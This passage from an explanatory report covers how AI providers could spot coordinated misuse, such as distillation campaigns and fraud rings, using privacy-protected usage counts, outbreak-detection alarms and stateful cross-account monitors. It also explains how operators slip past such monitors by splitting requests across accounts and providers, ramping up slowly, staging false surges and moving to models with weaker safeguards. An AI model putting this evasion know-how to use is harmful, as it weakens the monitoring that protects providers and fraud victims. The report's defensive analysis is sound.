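Publishing several counts at once also requires more noise if one account can appear in more than one of them. Urania adds five times as much noise to its keyword counts as it would if each conversation could contribute only one keyword.

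#### How a cap hides heavy use

The cap cancels out of the formula only because the formula compares a group's use with the noise. An analyst also has to compare the group's use with everyone else's, and the cap can matter far more in that comparison.

Suppose that on one day a million ordinary accounts send five requests each, or 5 million in total, and Alibaba's accounts send about 850 each, or nearly 3 million in total. The table shows how three caps affect the overall total, with ε = 1.

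| Most requests counted per account | Ordinary requests counted | Campaign requests counted | Rise in the total | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 0.35% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5,000,000 | 35,000 | 0.7% | 14 |
| 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 60% | 1,414 |

A cap of 10 leaves the ordinary users' total unchanged but removes almost 99% of the campaign's requests. The overall total then rises by 0.7% instead of 60%, and ordinary variation could easily hide a rise that small. The noise is tiny in comparison. Moonshot's campaign, which sent fewer than six requests a day per account, would lose few or no requests under the same cap.

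A cap of 1,000 preserves Alibaba's jump, and noise of about 1,400 hardly matters in a total of 5 million. But the same noise would overwhelm a narrow category with 400 accounts, so a single cap is unlikely to suit every category.

The provider could instead count the accounts that send more than 500 requests a day. Each account adds at most 1 to this count, so the noise at ε = 1 is only 1.4. If 200 accounts normally exceed that threshold, Alibaba's campaign would raise the count to about 3,700. As with shared payment cards, the provider would have to choose this measure in advance.

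It could also avoid a cap per account by protecting each conversation separately, as Urania does. Heavy users then count in full, but their privacy protection is weaker because the ε values of their conversations add up. Liu and colleagues therefore want to extend the guarantee to everything a user writes, which would again require a limit on what each user contributes.

### Thresholds and small conspiracies

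Swisscom also has an aggregation threshold, and withholds figures for any hectare with fewer than 20 SIM cards. This does little harm to epidemic forecasts, because quiet hectares account for few trips and the forecasts use totals for whole cantons. In AI usage statistics, a threshold could hide the small groups of accounts that misuse investigators are looking for.

AI providers set different minimum numbers of users in their published research. OpenAI sorts conversations into predefined categories and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users, according to Annamalai and colleagues. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI use at work, covers 15 million interactions and counts a task only if at least 25 users brought it to Google's AI. A ring of 30 accounts in a category of its own would meet Google's minimum but not OpenAI's.

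PPC Land reports that in 29% of occupations in the Google study, including fast food cooks and police patrol officers, no task reached the 25-user threshold. Readers of the published figures therefore cannot tell whether 24 people used AI for a task or nobody did. The same threshold on a misuse category could hide a working fraud ring.

A ring can also escape notice in a busy category, because the category easily passes the threshold but the ring makes little difference to its total. Thirty extra accounts would add 7.5% to the usual 400 for Polish parcel messages. Combining small categories until they pass the threshold, as Anthropic does with some of its clusters, can hide a ring in the same way. When Anthropic raises its minimum, its published data will protect larger groups of users, including larger rings.

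## Setting an alarm that is early and seldom wrong

A provider that has daily counts needs a rule for deciding which rises to investigate. Health agencies have used such rules for decades. Public Health England ran them every day on more than 12,000 series of counts, such as calls about diarrhoea to a telephone health line, according to *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019). Most of the rules estimate the count on a normal day, measure how far the actual count lies above it, and raise an alarm if ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

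### Estimating a normal day

Many European health agencies use a method that Farrington and colleagues introduced in 1996. Its current version, Farrington Flexible, estimates the baseline from about five years of weekly counts:

log μ = θ + βt + δ

μ is the expected count in week t, θ sets the general level, β is the growth rate and δ adjusts for the season.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which replaced Public Health England, had no such history for COVID-19. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency built a daily version. The agency replaced the seasonal adjustment with one for the day of the week and used only 42 days of counts, from 15 to 56 days before the day being checked. A fast-growing AI service would need to use a similarly short history.

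ChatGPT's growth shows why a baseline should account for the trend. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that people on its consumer plans sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later. Both figures are seven-day averages, which smooth out weekly variation. Volume grew by about 0.5% a day. If OpenAI had used the plain average of UKHSA's 42 days as its baseline, every ordinary day would have looked almost a fifth above normal.

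The growth has probably continued. OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), up from 700 million a year earlier. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, over time, people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks.

### Measuring the excess

The simplest measure of a surge is the standardised excess:

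z = (y − μ) / σ

Here y is the actual count, μ is the baseline and σ is the standard deviation, the typical distance between the count and the baseline. If a category of use normally has 2 million exchanges a day with a standard deviation of 100,000, a day with 2.3 million has a z of 3.

The result depends heavily on σ. If exchanges were independent, a count of 2 million would have a standard deviation of about 1,400, or 0.07%. Real counts vary far more, because the same news story, deadline or outage affects many users at once. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. Farrington's method allows for it by setting the variance, σ², to φ × μ and estimating φ from past data. In the example φ is 5,000. If the alarm were set as though exchanges were independent, an ordinary 5% rise would be about 70 standard deviations above the expected count.

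Farrington Flexible then reports an exceedance score:

X = (y − μ) / (U − μ)

U is a threshold, typically set so that a normal week should cross it only 0.5% of the time. The method raises an alarm when X reaches 1, and analysts can rank the alarms by their scores.

The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which the CDC uses, needs much less history. Its simplest rule, C1, takes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days and raises an alarm when the current day's value is more than three standard deviations above the mean. C2 skips the two most recent days and uses the seven before them, and C3 combines the C2 results of three days. A provider could start using these rules a week or two after creating a new category. But seven days always include a weekend, so the weekly rhythm inflates the standard deviation. A later CDC system therefore made separate calculations for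 weekdays and weekends.

### How far a large campaign stands out

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude a day. In its 2024 paper on Clio, Anthropic describes total traffic only as "millions of messages" daily.

The table therefore uses two assumed totals, plus ChatGPT's published figure for comparison. The other assumptions are that unexplained variation is 3% for the total and 5% for a category with 2% of the traffic, and that the whole campaign falls into that category.

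| Exchanges a day | Excess in the total, in standard deviations | Excess in the category, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million (assumed) | 1 | 30 |
| 1 billion (assumed) | 0.1 | 3 |
| 2.6 billion (ChatGPT, June 2025) | 0.04 | 1.1 |

Even the largest known campaign would be too small to notice in total usage. Within a single category, it would be obvious on a service handling 100 million exchanges a day, borderline at 1 billion and hard to see at ChatGPT's volume. A campaign that spread its requests evenly over ten such categories would have a tenth of the effect in each.

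Smaller groups have almost no effect. Twenty accounts that send 200 exchanges each add 4,000 exchanges to the category. That is 0.04 standard deviations at a total of 100 million, and less at higher totals.

### The price of finer categories

A category with 2% of the traffic is still broad. Chatterji and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. If a provider divided 100 million exchanges a day among 5,000 categories, the average category would have 20,000. If the standard deviation in such a category were 10%, or 2,000 exchanges, the twenty accounts would stand out by 2 standard deviations instead of 0.04.

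The price is more false alarms, because the provider now runs 5,000 tests a day. The table shows how many it should expect in a year without any misuse. The middle column assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The last column assumes the same standard deviation but heavier tails, meaning that extreme days are more common. (It uses Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a standard model for such data.)

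| Alarm threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms a year, normal errors | False alarms a year, heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 2,500, or 7 a day | About 10,700 |
| 4 | About 58 | About 3,300 |
| 5 | About one every two years | About 1,200 |

Suppose 20 campaigns a year are large enough to detect, and an alarm set at 4 catches 16 of them. If errors are normally distributed, 16 of the year's 74 alarms are real, a precision of about 22%. An investigator could easily check 74 alarms a year. If the errors have heavier tails, the same 16 real alarms come with about 3,300 false ones, and precision falls to 0.5%.

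Raising the threshold solves the problem only if errors are normally distributed. Going from 4 to 5 then removes 99% of the false alarms, compared with about 63% if the tails are heavier. A campaign must also be a quarter larger to reach the higher threshold.

Usage data probably have heavy tails, especially in narrow categories, where one company's new software or a popular prompt can double a count of 20,000 overnight. A provider can check this in its own records, since 5,000 categories produce about 1.8 million daily counts a year. If errors are normal and there is no campaign, only about 58 of those counts should be more than 4 standard deviations above the expected count.

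Statisticians have standard corrections for running many tests at once. One of them, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm equally among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a given day below 5%, each of the 5,000 categories is allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4.3. *An Algorithm for Early Outbreak Detection in Multiple Data Streams* warns that such corrections can be so conservative that they miss real outbreaks.

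The provider could instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *An Improved EWMA-Based Method for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Regions* describes a system that did this with disease counts from neighbouring regions and detected an outbreak of Salmonella in 2011. This approach allows more false alarms on days with more real ones. But both corrections rely on the probability of each count on a normal day, so they fail if the provider underestimates how often extreme counts occur on such days.

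The right number of alarms also depends on how many the people checking them can handle. Burkom (2003) requires that systems for detecting biological attacks keep the expected number of alerts to what health officials can manage with the resources they have. If each alarm takes an hour to check, seven a day would occupy one investigator almost full-time, and nearly all of them would be false.

### Adding up small excesses

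A daily threshold takes no account of previous days. Suppose a campaign adds 150,000 exchanges a day to the category of 2 million, an excess of 1.5 standard deviations. The count passes a threshold of 4 standard deviations only when random variation adds another 2.5, which happens about once in 160 days.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects such campaigns by adding up moderate excesses:

S(t) = max[0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k]

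S(t) is the running total on day t, and it never falls below zero. The formula subtracts an allowance, k, each day so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. Analysts often set k to half the rise they want to detect. The alarm goes off when S(t) passes a limit, h.

With k = 0.5, the campaign raises S by about 1 a day. If h is 8.5, the alarm goes off after about nine days instead of five months. This limit produces about as many false alarms as a daily threshold of 4, according to a standard approximation for normal, independent errors.

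CUSUM's advantage shrinks for larger campaigns. It would take about four days to detect an excess of 3 standard deviations, like Alibaba's in a total of 1 billion, and the daily threshold would take about six. Both would detect an excess of 30 standard deviations on the first day.

UKHSA used a simpler rule for the same purpose. It gave a local area a red rating if the count was above the baseline on 12 of the last 14 days, however small the differences, or above the alarm threshold on two of them. If each day is equally likely to fall above or below the baseline, independently of the others, the 12-day rule alone gives a red rating 0.65% of the time by chance. At that rate, about two of England's 316 local areas would be rated red by chance at any time, compared with about 32 of 5,000 categories.

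### Speed against false alarms

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated data, because then they know exactly when each outbreak began. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) first adjusted each method so that its false alarms came 100 days apart on average. Without this step, a method could look fast just because it raised more alarms.

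In one of their scenarios, outbreaks lasted 15 days and at their peak added about 22 cases a day to an average of 90. CUSUM with 56 days of history caught nearly 80% of these outbreaks, while C1 and C2 caught roughly a third or fewer. When C1 and C2 did catch an outbreak, they could be a day or two faster.

This is good evidence for CUSUM, but a provider could not copy the settings. One false signal every 100 days may suit a single hospital, but the same rate in each of 5,000 categories would mean 50 false signals a day. Fricker and colleagues set the limit h between 2.9 and 4.2, compared with 8.5 in the example above.

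Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, got much worse results for CUSUM. They tested 21 methods on simulated weekly data, using recommended or default settings, and four versions of CUSUM raised alarms in 40 to 44% of the weeks without an outbreak. Fricker and colleagues first removed trends and weekly patterns and then tuned the limit for each kind of series, which probably explains much of the difference.

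Across the 21 methods, the false positive rate ranged from 0.7% to 59.9%, and the share of outbreaks detected ranged from 43% to 89%. The methods that detected the most outbreaks also raised many false alarms. Bédubourg and Le Strat concluded that none was good enough to monitor a large surveillance system reliably. False alarms were 2.75 times as common in series with a rising trend, which could be a problem for AI services that are still growing.

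Their best precision, 68%, would also be much lower for rarer events. Outbreaks took up 6.2% of the weeks in their test. If outbreaks had taken up 0.1%, the same method's precision would have been about 3%.

Noufaily and colleagues compared daily methods, including RAMMIE, which Public Health England had developed for daily counts. RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than Farrington Flexible, but it raised alarms on 4.7% of the days without an outbreak, compared with 1.9% for Farrington Flexible. Across 5,000 categories, RAMMIE would produce about 235 false alarms a day and Farrington Flexible about 95.

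Part of the delay arose because the researchers adapted Farrington Flexible to daily data by giving it seven-day totals. If days vary independently, an excess of 3 standard deviations on one day amounts to only 1.1 standard deviations in a seven-day total, while the same excess every day for a week amounts to 7.9. Weekly totals therefore respond slowly at first but give a clearer signal once a campaign has lasted several days.

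The same method can also perform very differently from one simulation to another. In *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*, Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005) found that C1, C2 and C3 caught 60%, 71% and 82% of outbreaks, with false alarms on about 3 to 5% of normal days. Noufaily and colleagues found false alarms on 8%, 17% and 19% of days, again after switching to seven-day totals. A provider can't take a method's error rate from the literature, because the rate depends on the data and settings.

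### A campaign that hides in its own baseline

Suppose a campaign in the category of 2 million starts with 10,000 exchanges on the first day and adds another 10,000 every day. After 300 days it is as large as Alibaba's was at its peak, but each day's growth is only a tenth of a standard deviation.

C1 compares each day with the previous seven, which soon include the campaign. Those days are on average four days earlier, so the excess stays at 0.4 standard deviations however large the campaign becomes. CUSUM with k = 0.5 does not help, because it subtracts more each day than the campaign adds.

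Fricker and colleagues saw the same effect in their tests. When large outbreaks lasted longer, C1 and a version of CUSUM with seven days of history missed more of them. If they did not detect an outbreak early, it raised the baseline and became harder to detect.

UKHSA's 14-day gap between the baseline and the current day gives the alarm more time to detect the campaign. Ignoring random variation, the excess rises to about 1.8 standard deviations in the fourth week. It then shrinks, because the campaign's traffic raises the fitted trend just as growth of the service would, and after eight weeks it is back to zero, although the campaign now sends more than 500,000 exchanges a day. The daily excess would probably never cross a threshold of 4, but CUSUM with h = 8.5 would raise an alarm after about 18 days, before the baseline had absorbed the campaign.

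The provider cannot avoid the problem by leaving out the trend. The campaign makes the category grow by about 0.5% a day at first, roughly as fast as ChatGPT grew in the year to June 2025. A baseline that allows for such growth in honest use will also treat the same growth in misuse as normal.

A longer gap would protect the baseline better, but predictions are less accurate further ahead. In UKHSA's data, the typical error was about 40 cases for the first day after the baseline period and 103 for the fourteenth, when areas averaged 216 cases a day. If the unexplained variation in AI use grew by the same factor, an excess equal to 3 standard deviations on the first day would equal only about 1.2 on the fourteenth.

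Sudden campaigns in the past can also distort the baseline, so Farrington Flexible gives unusually high past counts less weight. This doesn't help against a slow campaign, because none of its days looks unusual. Reducing the weight too much can also cause false alarms. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues explain in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2016) that the original Farrington method raised too many, mainly because it discounted high counts too heavily and used too few weeks of data.

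### Launches that look like campaigns

A model launch that increases all traffic by 20% raises the category from 2 million to 2.4 million exchanges, an excess of 4 standard deviations. It also raises many other categories on the same day, which helps distinguish it from a campaign, since a campaign usually affects only a few.

A provider might try to remove the effect of launches by measuring each category's share of total traffic. UKHSA's model originally made a similar correction for the number of COVID-19 tests. When secondary school pupils in England began regular rapid testing in March 2021, the number of tests jumped, so the share that were positive fell. About a week later the number of tests dropped again, the share rose, and more areas received a red rating. Simms and colleagues judged these changes to be spurious and switched to plain case numbers. In an area they use as an example,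 the switch changed the rating from red to green.

Shares of AI traffic could mislead in the same way. Suppose a new image feature attracts 20 million extra exchanges a day to a service that normally has 100 million. A text category that stays at 2 million exchanges a day falls from 2% of the total to 1.67%. If the extra traffic disappears after two months, the category's share returns to 2%, which is 20% above a baseline from the launch period. If the standard deviation is 5% of the baseline, the alarm registers a rise of 4 standard deviations, although use of the category hasn't changed.

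RAMMIE adjusts for public holidays, and a provider could add a similar adjustment for launches, since it knows the dates in advance and could estimate the effect from earlier launches. But launches vary much more than public holidays do. If the provider instead estimates the effect from the launch week itself, it will count a campaign that begins that week as part of the launch effect. It could reduce this risk by estimating the effect from all categories together and looking for those that rose much more than the rest.

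### Testing the alarm before relying on it

UKHSA could not measure what share of real rises its alarm caught, because nobody knew exactly when and where those rises had occurred. An AI provider has the same problem with undiscovered campaigns, but it can test its alarm on past data from the campaigns it knows about.

Enki and colleagues developed a way to do this with real disease data. They split the weekly counts of more than 2,000 infectious organisms into a normal part and outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year and added them back. This kept the irregular shapes of real outbreaks and gave the researchers known outbreak dates to test against.

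A provider could make the split more precisely. It knows which accounts it banned, so if it still has their records, it can subtract their daily use from the counts. It can then add this use to other periods, shifting it by whole weeks so that the weekdays still match. It can also add only half or a tenth of the use to find the smallest campaign the alarm detects.

The categories must not depend on the campaigns in the test. If investigators created a category for coding prompts because they had found a distillation campaign among them, the alarm would perform better in the replay than it could have at the time. Replays also cover only campaigns that the provider found, and those it missed may be harder to detect.

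The provider should test the whole system on later months that it held out when setting the system up. It could choose the categories, k and thresholds with data from January to June, then run the alarm unchanged on July to December. Otherwise the alarm might fit only its original data, as Google Flu Trends did. The test should use only the counts that were available on each day and include at least one model launch.

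The alarm also has to outperform a simpler one, such as an alarm based on the daily number of flags from the classifiers most providers already run. Following Fricker and colleagues, the provider should first adjust both alarms to produce the same number of false alarms a year. For each replayed campaign, it can then measure how many days each alarm came before investigators confirmed the misuse by other means.

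The way missed campaigns are counted can change which alarm looks better. Suppose that, of ten campaigns, the usage alarm catches six, on average 12 days before confirmation, and the flag alarm catches nine, on average 9 days before. The usage alarm seems better by three days, but if a missed campaign counts as zero days of warning, it averages 7.2 days and the flag alarm 8.1. Hutwagner and colleagues left missed outbreaks out of their average, while Noufaily and colleagues gave them the worst possible score. A provider should report both the number of campaigns caught and the lead time for those campaigns.

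It should also repeat the comparison at several thresholds, since one alarm may be better when investigators can check ten alerts a week and the other when they can check only one. *Evaluation of Outbreak Detection Performance Using Multi-Stream Syndromic Surveillance for Influenza-Like Illness* describes a test in rural China that used seven thresholds for each method.

With so few known campaigns, the results will be uncertain. If an alarm catches 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 58% to 92%. Replaying the same campaign in many weeks shows how ordinary variation affects the alarm, but not how well it would detect a different kind of campaign.

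Finally, the provider should check which campaigns each alarm detects. A usage alarm that is slower than the flags on average could still be worth running if it detects campaigns that the flags miss. The dating-app studio is a possible example, because its conversations looked like ordinary role-play.

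## What changes when the people measured can adapt

The coronavirus could not react to Swisscom's trip counts. Swiss travellers could have kept trips out of the data by leaving their phones at home, but they would have gained nothing, because a canton's total had no consequences for any one traveller. But if an AI provider investigates unusual surges in usage, operators engaged in coordinated misuse keep their accounts for longer by making their activity look ordinary.

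Swiss travellers reacted to the epidemic, and many probably stayed at home because of news about rising case numbers. This did not make the trip counts misleading, since a person who cancels a trip usually meets fewer people. An operator of coordinated misuse, however, can change the provider's statistics without changing the harm by spreading the same requests over more accounts.

### Why a measure weakens once it has consequences

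In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people try to use it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law and quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four versions of the law, including an adversarial one in which opponents deliberately game the measure. Google Flu Trends became inaccurate even without opponents, partly because Google kept changing its search engine. An AI provider faces both that kind of drift and opponents.

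Research on strategic classification studies people who change their behaviour because a rule will judge them, such as loan applicants who open or close bank accounts to improve their credit scores. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) uses the field's standard model, in which each person chooses the change a that maximises:

f(x + a) − c(a, x)

Here x describes the person's current behaviour, f is the value of the judgement they get after the change, and c is the cost of changing. People adapt if the better judgement is worth more to them than the cost.

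Suppose a provider bans accounts that send more than 500 requests a day without a good explanation, and an operator needs 100,000 answers a day. The operator needs 118 accounts if each sends 850 requests, or 200 if each sends 500. If an account costs $5, the 82 extra accounts cost $410, while replacing the original 118 after a ban would cost $590, so the operator saves money by adapting before the first ban. When it adapts, the provider's count of heavy accounts falls by 118, although the operator collects as many answers as before.

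Some counts are harder to evade than others. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) distinguishes features that cause an outcome from features that merely accompany it. As people adapt, the accompanying features stop predicting the outcome as they once did, while the causal ones remain more reliable. In distillation, the number of useful answers is a causal feature, unlike the age of the accounts, because a company that collects fewer answers has less to train on. A provider should therefore prefer to count things that a campaign's operator needs. However, ordinary use hides a campaign best in the number of answers on a topic. Even Alibaba's campaign would have been hard to see in a single category of a service as large as ChatGPT.

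A provider can keep its thresholds secret, but *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people try to game a rule even when they don't know exactly what it is. Operators can also learn from refusals and bans. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A published daily count would give operators another way to check whether their activity is visible in the data.

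*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a compromise in which releasing part of the information helps honest people pass without telling others enough to pass too. For example, a provider could ask customers to register the accounts they use for large tests, without publishing the level of use that triggers a review.

### How operators reacted to bans and launches

Anthropic's disclosures give an idea of how fast operators adapt, although they cover only the campaigns it found. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax was responding to a launch rather than a ban, but a provider that counted only requests to the older model would have seen MiniMax's use fall by almost half while it was still collecting answers.

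When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic does not give dates, so "quickly" could mean hours or weeks. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same proxy services often work for several organisations. A surge in traffic from these accounts would not have shown which company was behind it.

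Proxy services make bans less effective because, according to Anthropic's February disclosure, they replace each banned account with a new one. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. This mixing makes the accounts look more ordinary on average, which weakens any statistic that depends on how unusual their requests are.

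Replacing banned accounts can leave a trace in usage statistics. Suppose a provider bans accounts that send 1 million of the 5 million daily requests in a category. The count falls to 4 million but returns to 5 million within five days, and most of the increase comes from accounts that were inactive before the ban. Ordinary users would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so a provider should watch its counts especially closely in the days after a ban.

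*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) turns this idea into an experiment. The provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts at randomly chosen times and checks whether their work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged a legitimate team with backup accounts 82 to 98% of the time. Twelve weekly rounds take about three months, and innocent users in the group would have slower service for part of that time.

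Operators can also automate their reactions. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Although this case concerns malware rather than usage statistics, an operator who responded to bans in the same way could change tactics several times before a provider had enough daily counts to notice a pattern.

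### When a fall in the count means departure

An operator can also move to another model. Zhipu tried to distil the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and the leading model of another US company. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these models because they considered their safeguards weaker. The switch would look like a success in Fable's statistics, even though the other company now faced a new campaign.

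Many campaigns use several providers from the start. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the campaigns involved Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The companies behind them sent requests through the providers' own APIs, cloud companies, resellers and proxies, so each provider could see only part of the activity.

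Suppose a campaign would exceed one provider's baseline by 4 standard deviations, enough to raise an alarm. If the campaign's operator divides it equally among four providers of the same size, each sees an excess of only 1 standard deviation. Adding the four counts together raises this to 2 if ordinary use varies independently at each provider, because the combined excess is as large as before but the combined standard deviation is twice as large.

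Operators who switch to running open models on their own computers, as some attackers have, disappear from every provider's statistics. These models may be less capable than the best commercial ones, but that matters little for a task like writing parcel-fraud messages.

A fall in measured misuse is hard to interpret, as Anthropic's recent defences against distillation show. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90 to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (Reuters, 2026) describes the same fall in terms of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

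The benefit to distillers may have fallen by less. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article on the announcement, that Anthropic found a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained on summaries of the reasoning still scored 71.8%. Anthropic's figure also leaves out whatever the same companies collect from other providers. 许 also reports Anthropic's warning that attackers will turn to less protected models unless other developers build similar defences.

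*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. If a provider drives an operator to an equally capable model elsewhere, the provider's own count falls but the harm stays the same. If that model has fewer safeguards, the harm could grow.

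An operator who disappears from the count may have given up, moved to a competitor, downloaded an open model or learned to look like an ordinary user, and the count is the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, a provider needs a record of outcomes over time that does not depend on its own detection. If the Polish parcel count returns to 400 but banks still receive as many reports of parcel fraud as before, the fraudsters have probably only changed their methods or their provider.

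### Surges staged to waste investigators' time

Operators could also raise a count to cause false alarms. In the earlier example with 5,000 categories, an average category had 20,000 exchanges a day, and 8,000 extra ones were enough to reach a threshold of 4 standard deviations. Software can easily send that many. If one investigator can check seven alarms a day and an operator causes seven false ones, a real alarm may wait until the next day.

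The campaigns described above show no sign of this tactic. Staging a surge uses up accounts and money, and it gives investigators a lead if they connect those accounts with the operator's other ones. The tactic would be more dangerous if every alarm automatically triggered a limit on the whole category, because anyone could then disrupt a legitimate company's service by staging a surge in the category it uses. A person should therefore review each alarm before the provider restricts anyone.

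### Linking evidence across accounts

The main alternative to aggregate counts is a monitor that compares conversations from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues describe one in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, where "stateful" means that the monitor keeps a record of earlier conversations. The researchers built an automated hacking system that divided its task among several accounts. A standard monitor, which scores one conversation at a time, caught this system only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

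The stateful monitor handles each new request in four steps:

1. A language model gives the conversation a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, as Clio does with its summaries.
3. The monitor compares these numbers with the centre of each existing cluster. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the conversation joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly. If not, the conversation starts a new cluster.
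4. If the conversation has a high score, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious conversations from other accounts, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the request.

A cluster qualifies for the last step when its k highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and each of them is above a minimum. Suppose k is 3, the minimum is 0.25 and the threshold is 1.2. One account asks for text messages about a missed parcel and scores 0.3. Another asks for a web page that collects a redelivery fee and scores 0.5. A third wants software that sends texts to 50,000 numbers and scores 0.6. The monitor would allow each of these requests on its own. If all three end up in the same cluster because they concern the same courier, their scores add up to 1.4, and the language model reads them together. (The researchers tested the monitor only on hacking,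 so it might not group fraud requests this well.)

Clio sorts conversations in batches, which would take too long to repeat for every request. With running clusters, the monitor might compare a new conversation with 5,000 cluster centres instead of 10 million earlier conversations. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the language model rarely had to read a cluster. A provider can therefore refuse a request during an attack, whereas daily counts are ready only the next morning.

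#### How many attacks it caught

Brown and colleagues mixed the conversations that made up their split attacks with harmless ones, many of them from AI agents that write software. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something. The last column converts this rate into false flags per million harmless conversations.

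| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate | False flags per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% | 27,200 |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 23,500–30,900 |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% | 90,100 |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% | 43,000 |

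With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one and a false positive rate of 1.47%, the stateful monitor caught about five more campaigns out of every 50 than the standard one. When both caught 85% of campaigns, the stateful monitor raised fewer than half as many false flags. It also caught attacks up to 31% sooner, measured by the number of steps the attacker had taken.

But 14,700 false flags per million harmless conversations is a lot. If there are 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, a million harmless conversations come with 10,000 harmful ones. Even if the monitor flagged all 10,000, its precision would be only 40%. Real misuse is probably much rarer. With ten harmful conversations per million, precision at the same false positive rate could not exceed 0.07%. A service with 10 million conversations a day would wrongly refuse something in about 147,000 of them.

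These figures may be too pessimistic, because the test used a deliberately strict policy and much of the harmless traffic was software work, which resembles hacking more than a request for a recipe does. A refused request also harms an innocent user much less than a banned account does.

The researchers write that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, but the table does not show this clearly. The monitor led by 6 to 12 percentage points when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 10 to 1, and by 11 points at 100 to 1, though at different false positive rates. The table does show that catching about 85% of campaigns requires more false flags when harmful conversations are rarer. The ratio in real traffic could be far above 100 to 1, and these results do not show how the monitor would perform at such ratios.

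#### The test with human attackers

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and clusters, and they made more than 100,000 attempts. The researchers used the weaknesses these attacks exposed to improve the monitor. They also found that it caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, because attackers reused variants of the same attempt across accounts.

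Brown and colleagues do not consider the problem solved, because a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. The figures in the table also come from the automated attack, which the researchers designed to get past a standard monitor. Operators who studied the stateful monitor might get past it more often.

### What groups of accounts give away

In his study of query monitoring, Khilar asks what a provider can learn from the requests alone if operators have removed every other link between their accounts, such as shared payment cards. He inserted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts into real WildChat conversations and tested his monitor on 17 weeks of data that he had not used to design it. The monitor caught simple distillation campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

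These campaigns supplied an unrealistically large share of the accounts, 14 to 50%. Khilar found no usable monitor when campaigns supplied 2.5% or less. A campaign with fifty accounts on a service with 100,000 would supply 0.05%.

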